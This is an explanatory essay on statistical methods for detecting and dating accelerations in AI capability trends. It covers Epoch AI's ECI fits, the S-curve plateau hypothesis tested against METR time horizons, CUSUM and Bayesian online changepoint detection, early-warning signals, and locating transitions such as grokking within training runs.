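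In December 2025 Epoch AI used information criteria to test whether growth in its capabilities index had accelerated. The data covered 149 models released over four years, seventeen of which set a record. Epoch AI fitted a single straight line and a line whose slope changes once, trying 5,000 possible dates for the change. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the index's growth rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's headline reported this as a "90% acceleration", though the increase is closer to 85%.

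As before, the misfit is n × ln(S/n). AIC adds 2 to this for each coefficient, and BIC adds ln(n) for each. Lower is better, and an AIC lower by Δ corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(Δ/2). The kink lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6, a ratio of 13.5 in its favour. It also had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets, and the lower BIC in about 80%.

Epoch AI left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later work. Its published scores are enough to add two more shapes, a quadratic and a pair of separate lines that divide the records at o1-mini, the first reasoning model among them:

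| Shape | Coefficients | Sum of squares | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Kink on 8 April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines, divided at o1-mini | 4 | 133 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

The quadratic has no break, and its velocity climbs steadily from 6 to 16 points a year. Against this curve, the kink's evidence ratio falls from 13.5 to about 3.4, which is weak evidence. Even that ratio is slightly too high, because both criteria count the kink's date as one ordinary coefficient even though it was found by searching.

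The first four records are a problem for every shape. They date from before 2023, climb from 104 to 119 in about three months, and have very wide error bars. With them excluded, the quadratic's AIC is 26.8, compared with 18.6 for the April kink and 17.2 for the separate lines, so a break looks far better than a smooth curve. But this result depends heavily on GPT-4, the only record of 2023. Its score of 125.8 makes the trend before 2024 look nearly flat, though Epoch AI's interval for it runs from 114.6 to 132.7.

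### Epoch AI's test on later data

In April 2026 Epoch AI returned to the question, fitting more curves to more measures and using held-out prediction to compare them. The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers prepared four versions of each measure, because the choice of models can change the shape of a trend. One version kept only models that set a record on release. Another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by carrying the last record forward and the other by drawing a straight line to the next one. The daily series keep a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

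They then fitted eight curves to each version, with t in years since the first reading:

| Curve | Level at time t |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | a straight line, or one with a kink if BIC prefers it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
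| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means faster-than-exponential growth. The hyperbola reaches infinity at t₀.

To validate each curve, Epoch AI fitted it to the data up to a starting date (June 2024 for the ECI) and measured its errors on later data. It then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. It measured errors on the next point and over 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen six months as the main test in advance. Six months is long enough to be a real forecast and short enough to repeat a few times in the available data.

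Finally, the researchers checked how stable the ranking was. They dropped each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the observations for the daily series, and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of "best-performing" curves. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly sped up relative to a single line. The reasoning split did best across the three. Several upward-bending curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusions held in all four versions of the data.

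WeirdML V2 was the only one of the four measures that a single straight line predicted best. Its models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The other three measures rely on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and this kind of training works well. Alternatively, progress on WeirdML V2 may have sped up undetected, because the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

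The held-out test is better evidence than a good fit to old data. It penalises a shape whose coefficients fail to predict, but it doesn't correct for hindsight in choosing which shapes to test. Someone forecasting in June 2024 is unlikely to have included a reasoning split. The ECI test also spans only about 22 months, so it contains fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods.

Although an uneven scale could have produced an apparent acceleration in the time horizon, correcting for the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes would probably make the acceleration larger. Nguyen and Fithian found task difficulty to be nearly flat in that range, so horizons should rise easily through it. In the data that Epoch AI republished, the horizon took 21 months to rise sevenfold from GPT-4 (5 minutes, March 2023) to o1 (39 minutes, December 2024), mostly inside that range. The next sevenfold rise,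 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, took 11 months.

### April or September 2024

The two Epoch AI studies describe much the same history but date the change differently. One fits a trend with a kink and finds that progress sped up in April 2024, with a 90% interval for the date from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval ends 24 days before OpenAI released o1-mini, so on this reading the first reasoning models arrived too late to have caused the change. The other study splits the models by type, which makes the change start with o1-mini in September 2024.

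The difference comes from whether the lines have to meet. In the seventeen records, the separate lines have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, and the later one starts 4.7 points above the earlier one. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one in October 2023, almost a year before o1-mini. A kinked line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher level, and the best fit puts the kink in April 2024.

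The two shapes differ by 0.7 in AIC, too little to choose between them. The split was placed at o1-mini partly in hindsight. If that choice counts as a fifth coefficient, the split's AIC rises to 45.0 and the kink has the lower AIC.

Outside knowledge favours the split, because a new kind of model can raise the level suddenly. But even if the split is right, it does not isolate the cause. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers began to use more computing for each answer and more reinforcement learning, and to train models to reason at length. On the time horizon, the kink model put a 40% acceleration in October 2024 instead of April. These findings give little support to an explanation that depends on the change happening in a particular month.

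### The S-curve hypothesis

All of Epoch AI's smooth curves are either straight or bend upwards, so the study could not have found a gradual slowdown. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed that one was coming. They took METR's time horizons for fifteen record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve directly to the minutes:

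h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the sigmoid function. An S-curve grows fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows after that. METR had reported that such a fit put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit put it on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

They also proposed a reason. In their second model, a base model's ability and its reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and the two multiply:

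h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d)).

The base ability b and the reasoning ability r both rise from 0 to 1, and r is zero for models without reasoning. In the fit, b has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and r on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of gains just as those from larger models and more data ran out, so the combined curve kept looking exponential. The curve would level off without another breakthrough of the same size.

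According to a theorem in the paper, the product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first inflection, then at a rate that falls as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last. The theorem does not cover 2024, when the measured growth rate rose, because the growth rate of such a product can only fall. The fitted model allows a rise because reasoning enters as a term added to 1, which lets growth speed up for a while when r starts to rise.

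The numerical case for the S-curve is weaker than it looks. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues scored both curves in minutes. On that scale, a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, counts about 900 times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, at 5 minutes, so the curve that passes closest to the last few models gets the lower error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they measured all errors on the data used for fitting, and that their models have more coefficients.

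METR's more basic objection is that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown.

Ge and colleagues offered their model as a plausible alternative and accepted that exponential growth might continue. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are, and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts. One obvious way is to compare this forecast with later measurements.

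### Testing the plateau

The single S-curve can be checked first because it implies a low ceiling. The curve was halfway to that ceiling on 6 June 2025. METR's readings around that date were 91 minutes for o3 in April and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

In December 2025, before the paper came out, METR published a higher reading of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's list of models stops just before that model. The reading is weak evidence on its own, because METR (2026) gives it a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

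Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does settle it. Its horizon was about 12 hours, and the bottom of the interval quoted by Cotra is 5.3 hours, well above the ceiling. METR had enlarged its task set by then, so the two scales are not identical, but most older models moved little. In March METR (2026) tried other ways of calculating the figure:

| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
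|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Largest correction for noisy task times that METR could not rule out (60%) | 4.8 hours |

The ceiling of 3.3 hours is below all of them. Several corrections together could lower the estimate that far, but only if all of them were near their largest values.

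The old exponential's forecast for the same reading was also far too low. Doubling every seven months from 162 minutes in November 2025 gives 3.5 hours in February 2026. The S-curve implied that growth would fall below the long-run trend, but the reading was above it.

The two-part model is harder to tell from an exponential because it stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Ge and colleagues do not state its ceiling, but the equations limit it. By July 2026, b and r have both passed their inflections, so each is more than halfway to its maximum, and the horizon can rise at most fourfold from there. If the old seven-month doubling had carried the horizon to about 5.6 hours by then, the ceiling is at most 23 hours. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Cotra's January forecast for the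 end of 2026, which extrapolated the trend and allowed for some acceleration, had its 80th percentile at about the same length.

The measurements since July don't show growth levelling off either. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some AI capabilities still improving exponentially. METR also assessed progress inside Anthropic that month. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found capabilities advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate. Still, a plateau would need a ratio well below 1, which is outside the reported interval.

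The dates and ceilings in the February paper were therefore wrong. Its underlying idea, that progress comes in waves that each level off, could still be right, because a curve with another wave or a higher ceiling would fit all the measurements so far.

### What the early part of a curve can decide

When an S-curve has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential it started on is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The ratio between the two therefore depends only on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling.

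| Level as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by S-curve |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 5.0 |

The error bars on METR's horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. A single reading therefore can't reveal a ceiling until the level is at least half the ceiling. A series of readings can reveal it somewhat earlier, but at 10% of the ceiling the gap is too small to detect with any realistic series.

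Upward curves are just as hard to tell apart. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of growth in ability to METR's data on individual tasks: a straight line (meaning the time horizon grows exponentially), a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling. All four predicted left-out data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The straight line reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average and the quadratic in November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. For a horizon of 125 years, the straight line gave July 2032 and the quadratic December 2029. The analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but fitting it to the data barely changed the date assumed beforehand.

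A series like this is still enough to measure the recent growth rate, rule out any ceiling below the levels already reached, and reject a forecast that gives a date and a level, as happened with the forecast of a plateau at 3.3 hours. It provides almost no evidence about a ceiling ten times the current level. If the horizon is 40 hours and the ceiling is 400, today's readings would be only 10% below a pure exponential. At an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take another 11 months to reach half the ceiling, where it would be a factor of two below the exponential.

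## Watching a series as new points arrive

All the tests so far start from a complete series. An evaluator who monitors a training run, or the frontier as new models come out, has to decide after every reading whether the old trend still holds. Rerunning one of these tests after each reading produces too many false alarms, because every rerun is another chance for noise to push the test statistic past the critical value.

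### How false alarms add up

Suppose the true level never changes, and an evaluator checks after each reading whether it has moved, with a critical value that noise exceeds 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of checks:

| Checks so far | Each check uses only the newest reading | Each check uses the average of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
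| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

The last column grows more slowly because neighbouring checks share most of their data, but it keeps growing, and a false alarm is eventually certain. Rerunning a sup-F test after every model release has the same problem.

If monitoring will stop on a known date, the analyst can extend the bootstrap for finished series. The analyst generates artificial series without a break, reruns the test after each point, just as on the real series, and raises the critical value until only 5% of the artificial series ever set off an alarm.

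Open-ended monitoring needs a different measure, since any fixed threshold will eventually give a false alarm. Statisticians use the average number of readings between false alarms and compare it with the detection delay, the average number of readings from a real break to the alarm. A stricter threshold increases both.

A simple rule raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. Noise alone triggers it 0.27% of the time, so false alarms come about 370 readings apart on average (SigmaXL, *Average Run Length (ARL)*). The gaps between them have a standard deviation about equal to their average, and one in ten is shorter than 40 readings. Because the rule uses only the latest reading, it is slow to detect a small shift. If the level shifts by one standard deviation, each new reading has only a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, and the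 average delay is 44 readings.

### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published a faster method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they amount to something. To watch for a rise:

1. Subtract the expected value from the new reading and divide by the standard deviation of the noise. Call the result z.
2. Update the sum: S = max(0, previous S + z − k). The sum starts at 0.
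3. Raise an alarm when S exceeds the threshold h.

The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero when nothing has changed. The statistics program JMP sets k by default to half the shift δ that the user wants to detect. If readings are normally distributed, a shift in their mean from 0 to δ multiplies the probability density of a reading z by a factor whose logarithm is δ(z − δ/2). Setting k = δ/2 therefore makes the sum proportional to the accumulated evidence for a shift. According to the University of the Aegean's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), no other chart with the same interval between false alarms detects that shift sooner on average.

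Suppose a developer gives the same test to every weekly version of a model. The score has long averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 2, and a change to the training data before week 6 raises the true average to 52. With k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Week | Score | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 48.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 49.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
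| 6 | 53.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 51.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 53.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 50.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 52.8 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 52.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 49.8 | −0.1 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 53.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 51.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 52.6 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

The alarm comes in week 15, after ten readings at the new level. Every score was less than two standard deviations above 50, so the three-standard-deviation rule would not have triggered. The sum was last zero in week 5, which correctly dates the shift to week 6.

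Textbooks often give 465 readings as the average interval between false alarms for k = 0.5 and h = 5. Tables from the software company SAS confirm this figure, but it applies to a chart that detects both rises and falls. A chart that detects only rises averages 931 readings between false alarms. Either chart takes 10.4 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

A standard approximation gives nearly the same numbers. With d = δ − k and b = h + 1.166, the average number of readings before an alarm is

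(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²).

The formula gives 938 with no shift (d = −0.5) and 10.3 with a shift of one standard deviation (d = 0.5).

This is about four times as fast as the single-reading rule, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading rule is faster only for very large jumps. For a shift of three standard deviations, it needs 2.0 readings on average, while the CUSUM needs 2.6.

### CUSUM on a series of model releases

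Thirteen reasoning models set a record on the ECI in 21 months, or about 7.5 a year. At that pace, the SAS figures for a chart that watches only for rises, with k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, work out as follows:

| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | In years | Delay in readings | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 118 | 16 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 335 | 45 | 8.4 | 13 |
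| 5 | 931 | 124 | 10.4 | 17 |

Each extra unit of h roughly triples the interval between false alarms but adds only two readings to the detection delay. For a factory that measures thousands of parts, h = 5 is a good tradeoff. For frontier models, it means taking almost a year and a half to detect a change in order to limit false alarms to one a century, so a threshold of 2 or 3 makes more sense.

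The delay is shorter for a kink than for a small jump, because the readings move further and further from the old trend. The ECI records scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 1.16 points. If velocity doubled from 14.2 to 28.4 points a year, each new record would be 1.6 standard deviations further above the old line than the one before. Ignoring noise, the sum would be 1.1, then 3.9, then 8.3, passing h = 5 at the third record, after about five months. A 30% acceleration would take six records to detect, or about ten months.

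All these figures depend on the evaluator knowing the old trend exactly, and for the ECI that is far from true. One year after the last of the thirteen records, the extrapolated line has a standard error of 1.15 points, about as large as the scatter of the readings. Steady progress could therefore look like a shift of one standard deviation because the original slope estimate was slightly off. An evaluator who simulates the false-alarm rate should re-estimate the trend in every artificial series, so that the simulated rate includes the effect of this error.

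### Bayesian online detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that doesn't need a known starting level. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of readings since the last break. The analyst also has to say in advance how often breaks occur. In the simplest version a break is equally likely after any reading, with probability H = 1/λ, where λ is the average number of readings between breaks. When a reading arrives, the program does the following:

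1. For each possible run length, it calculates how probable the new reading is, using only the earlier readings in that run.
2. It multiplies this figure by the run length's current probability.
3. It gives a share 1 − H of each product to the possibility that the run continues, which makes the run one reading longer.
4. It gives the remaining share H to the possibility that a new run starts with the next reading, and adds these shares together.
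5. It divides everything by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a score has averaged 50 for a long time, with a noise of 2, and the analyst expects the level after a break to lie around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Then the scores 56, 55 and 57 arrive. The table gives the probability that a new run began with one of these readings, under two assumptions about how often breaks occur:

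| New score | Break every 50 readings | Break every 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 55 | 83% | 19% |
| 57 | 99.9% | 99% |

A score of 56 is about 15 times as probable under a new run as under the old one. If breaks come once every 50 readings on average, the score raises the odds of a break from 1 to 49 to 15 to 49, a probability of 23%. An analyst who thought breaks were twenty times rarer would need about one more reading to be convinced. With a smaller shift, the assumed break rate would matter for much longer.

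With a constant H, the program assigns probability H to a run length of zero whatever the data, because the first reading of such a run hasn't arrived yet. An alarm therefore has to use the total probability of short runs, such as those of one to five readings.

Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for measurements taken down a borehole, where the breaks are boundaries between rock layers, and for daily returns on the Dow Jones index. They used 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. For ECI records, someone who expects a break every three years would set λ to about 22. That number is hard to justify, so it is better to run the method with several values.

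In all three of their examples, the readings within a run are independent draws from one distribution. A rising trend would therefore produce false breaks, as it does in PELT. Since step 1 only needs a probability for the next reading, an analyst can replace the constant level with a line of unknown level and slope. Recognising a new line takes more readings than recognising a new level, because two readings after a break give very little information about the slope.

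### A detector built for AI progress

Ho and colleagues tested how soon a detector could identify an acceleration on the capability scale that became the ECI. They generated artificial accelerations because very few real ones have occurred.

A typical simulation covers 2020 to 2030 and contains 600 models with random release dates. Their capability rises in a straight line, at a rate based on the real trend of 0.55 units a year, until the start of 2027, when the rate at least doubles. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation drops scores below 5% or above 95%. The detector estimates capabilities using only the remaining scores, searches the frontier models for the best break date, and reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

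With moderate noise and all models accelerating, the detector found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. The detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

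In simulations with no acceleration, however, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. This makes the short delay less impressive, because a detector that often raises false alarms will sometimes raise an alarm by chance just after a real change. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

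Suppose one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the detector catches 90% of them. Then 21% of its alarms would be real if its false-alarm rate were 38%, compared with 67% if the rate were 5%.

One problem is that a slope ratio, which Anthropic also uses, doesn't account for noise. With the ECI's scatter and 7.5 records a year, a slope fitted to three records has a standard error of about 6 points a year. If the trend is a steady 6 points a year, the later slope would be more than double the true slope about 17% of the time, even at a single date fixed in advance. This would happen only about 1% of the time on a steady trend of 14 points a year. The same threshold therefore gives very different false-alarm rates on different series, and searching for the best date raises all of them.

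On the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. That result came from a single check on a finished series that continued for more than a year after the break, so we can't tell from it whether the detector would have raised an alarm in the summer of 2024. Ho and colleagues call their method "ad hoc" and suggest borrowing from sequential testing. The most direct improvement would be to use simulation to find the threshold that gives an agreed interval between false alarms, and then measure the detection delay again.

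### Warnings before the change

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to detect some transitions before they happen, mainly by looking for critical slowing down. A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, but as it nears a tipping point, the force that pulls it back weakens and the return takes longer. The effects of successive disturbances then accumulate, so the readings vary more and each one more closely resembles the one before it.

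In a simple model, x is the distance from the usual state, and the next reading equals a·x plus fresh noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between neighbouring readings, called the autocorrelation, is then a, and the variance of the readings is 1/(1 − a²). The value of a reaches 1 at the tipping point.

| Autocorrelation a | Variance | Readings until half a disturbance has faded |
|---|---|---|
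| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 |

An analyst removes any trend from the series, calculates both quantities in a moving window, and checks whether they rise. The usual measure of the rise is Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of windows in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A steady rise gives 1 and no trend gives about 0.

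*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews the conditions this method needs. Whatever pushes the system towards its tipping point must act slowly compared with the system's recovery time, and the readings must come often enough to catch individual recoveries. Each window should hold at least 30 to 50 readings. Even with 30 readings per window, a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.8 is only about 1.6 standard errors. Frontier releases are too infrequent for this method, since 30 records take four years. A training run can supply enough readings if the developer measures often.

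Recovery doesn't slow down before every kind of transition. A random fluctuation or an outside shock can push a stable system into a different state, and conditions can change faster than the system can follow. Recovery need not slow down first in any of these cases. Switching to new training data halfway through a run is an example of an outside shock. The abruptness of a transition doesn't determine whether recovery slows down first. Lavie and colleagues noted that a first-order transition need not be preceded by growing fluctuations, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that slowing down does occur if the system stays in its old state until that state stops being stable.

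Variance alone can also mislead. In the model above, doubling the variance of the fresh noise doubles the variance of the readings, although a stays the same and no tipping point is nearer. In some systems, variance and autocorrelation fall before a transition. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) point out in *Early warning signals* that slowing down and abrupt shifts can each occur without the other. According to Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, whole classes of systems without critical transitions always show the signals.

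Even when early warning signals work, a lower alarm threshold catches more real events but also raises more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but also gave false alarms in more than half of the cases where no collapse was coming. At two standard deviations, the false-alarm rate fell to about 10%, but the signals caught at most 65% of the real cases. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold before relying on a signal. If the curve shows that the available data can't distinguish real events from false alarms, the only remedy is to collect more data.

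### Signals before grokking

The evidence from AI training is thin, and most of it concerns grokking in small networks. Theory gives some reason to expect slowing down. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simplified setting with a critical point at which the memorising and generalising solutions exchange stability. Near that point, the loss barely changes in some directions, so training can stay around an almost stable solution for a very long time. The paper conjectures, without proof, that grokking elsewhere has the same cause.

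*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks spectral entropy, which is high when many directions inside a network matter about equally and low when a few dominate. Grokking follows once the entropy falls to a threshold. The time left until then is roughly proportional to the entropy's distance above the threshold raised to the power 1.65, so halving the distance cuts the remaining time by about two thirds. The paper reports an average warning of 12,000 steps, about half the training budget.

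That warning is less useful than it sounds because the paper counts it from the first step at which the prediction is within 20% of the true value, and nobody can identify that step until the network has grokked. The formula also leaves nearly half of the variation in the remaining time unexplained, and the researchers fitted it only to runs that grokked.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a different signal, the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In 13 runs on SCAN, a test of translating commands into sequences of actions, 12 networks grokked, and in 11 of them the defect rose sharply beforehand. The signal came roughly halfway through the 1,700 or so steps that grokking took at the highest learning rate, and after only 3,000 of about 115,000 steps at the lowest.

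The signal gives very little information about timing. After it appears, the wait can be as long as the run so far or nearly forty times as long. The paper's formula for the lead time has an R² of 0.99, but a close fit is almost guaranteed when the lead time makes up most of the total time it is compared with. For the slowest runs, the published coefficients give a lead time of about 140,000 steps, longer than the runs themselves.

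*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that the size of the defect separates runs that grok from runs that don't, but only in retrospect. It concludes that such local measurements may not be enough to predict grokking.

For language models, *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports critical slowing down in generated text from around training step 100. At intermediate settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is, the frequency of proper nouns takes longer to settle over the course of the text. This slowing is a property of the text from one checkpoint and isn't an early sign of a jump in a score. A monitor for a large model would also need to follow each capability separately because, as Barez and colleagues note, most transitions are too small to show in the overall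 loss.

### Studying only the systems that tipped

A signal that appears before every known transition may still be worthless if it appears just as often when no transition follows. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how the choice of cases can create such a signal. The title refers to a courtroom error. In a 1968 California case, an expert put the chance that a random person would match a description at less than 1 in 12 million, and the lower court treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. This was a mistake because several innocent people may match in a large population.

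Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point, but 266 of 1,000 simulated populations still collapsed by chance. The researchers calculated the usual indicators from the 500 readings before each collapse. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation were more common in these populations than in the full set, though the same process had produced them all.

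This happens because a population can collapse by chance only through a quick series of losses that outpaces its tendency to return to its normal size. The readings during such a series have high variance, and each resembles the last. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the point to any large chance deviation, including those that end in recovery. Most populations showing the signals at that moment were about to recover, so the signals had no predictive value here.

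A more specific method performed better in the simulations. Boettiger and Hastings fitted a model of a system approaching a tipping point and found no sign of an approach in any of the 266 cases, but they warn that such models can still give wrong results. The dependable solution is to repeat the experiment and keep every run, whatever its outcome, which ecologists can rarely do in the wild. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* notes that validation studies assess signals after the outcome is known, while a manager has to act without knowing a population's fate.

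AI researchers are better placed, because they can train the same network again with another seed. The grokking studies have made only partial use of this. The spectral-entropy formula leaves out the runs that never grokked, and the SCAN experiment had only one such run. Even if the signal gave no false alarm in that run, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 95% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). With 20 such runs and no false alarms, the limit would be 14%, and getting it below 5% would take 59.

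## Finding transitions inside a training run

Frontier models are released too rarely to give more than a few readings a year, but a developer can save checkpoints of a training run as often as storage allows. If a score jumps between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the developer can rerun that stretch and save every tenth step. Training the same network with other seeds shows whether the jump recurs. If one component seems responsible, the developer can remove it, or penalise it during training, and check whether the jump still happens. Without such an intervention, the developer can't rule out that two quantities that change at the same step share a cause.

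### Grokking and induction heads

Much of this research goes back to two examples. The first is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. In a common version of the experiment, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learns to add two numbers modulo 113. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated this version with 40 seeds in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. The transformer soon memorises the training sums, but its loss on other sums drops sharply only after a long plateau. Behind this drop, the network more gradually builds a circuit that represents numbers as combinations of waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that researchers can track the parts of this circuit before the loss drops.

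The other example is the induction head, a type of attention head, which is one of the separate units that carry out a transformer's attention. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes how an induction head copies earlier text. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and "Dr" comes up again, the head attends to "Okafor" and makes it more probable as the next word. To measure this, a researcher gives the model 50 random tokens twice in a row and records, for each token in the second copy, how much attention the head pays to the token that followed it in the first copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have memorised the sequence. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear rapidly at a certain point in training. They argued that these heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, its ability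 to use earlier text to predict what follows.

### Comparing whole output distributions

To find transitions like these, a researcher usually has to choose a score first. Arnold and colleagues instead compare everything a model might write before and after each candidate point:

1. Pick a point midway between two checkpoints, and take the L checkpoints on each side of it.
2. Average the output probabilities over the left group to get P_left, and over the right group to get P_right.
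3. Calculate a distance between the two averages.
4. Repeat for every candidate point and look for a peak.

One such distance is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |P_left(x) − P_right(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible output x. It is 0 if the two groups behave identically and 1 if they never give the same output. Arnold and colleagues mostly use a related measure, the linear dissimilarity, because it is easier to estimate reliably. It works out to

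D = ½ Σ (P_left(x) − P_right(x))² / (P_left(x) + P_right(x)).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no, and six checkpoints answer yes with probabilities 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. With L = 2, there are three candidate points:

| Checkpoints compared | Average yes, left | Average yes, right | Total variation | Linear dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
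| 2–3 and 4–5 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 3–4 and 5–6 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

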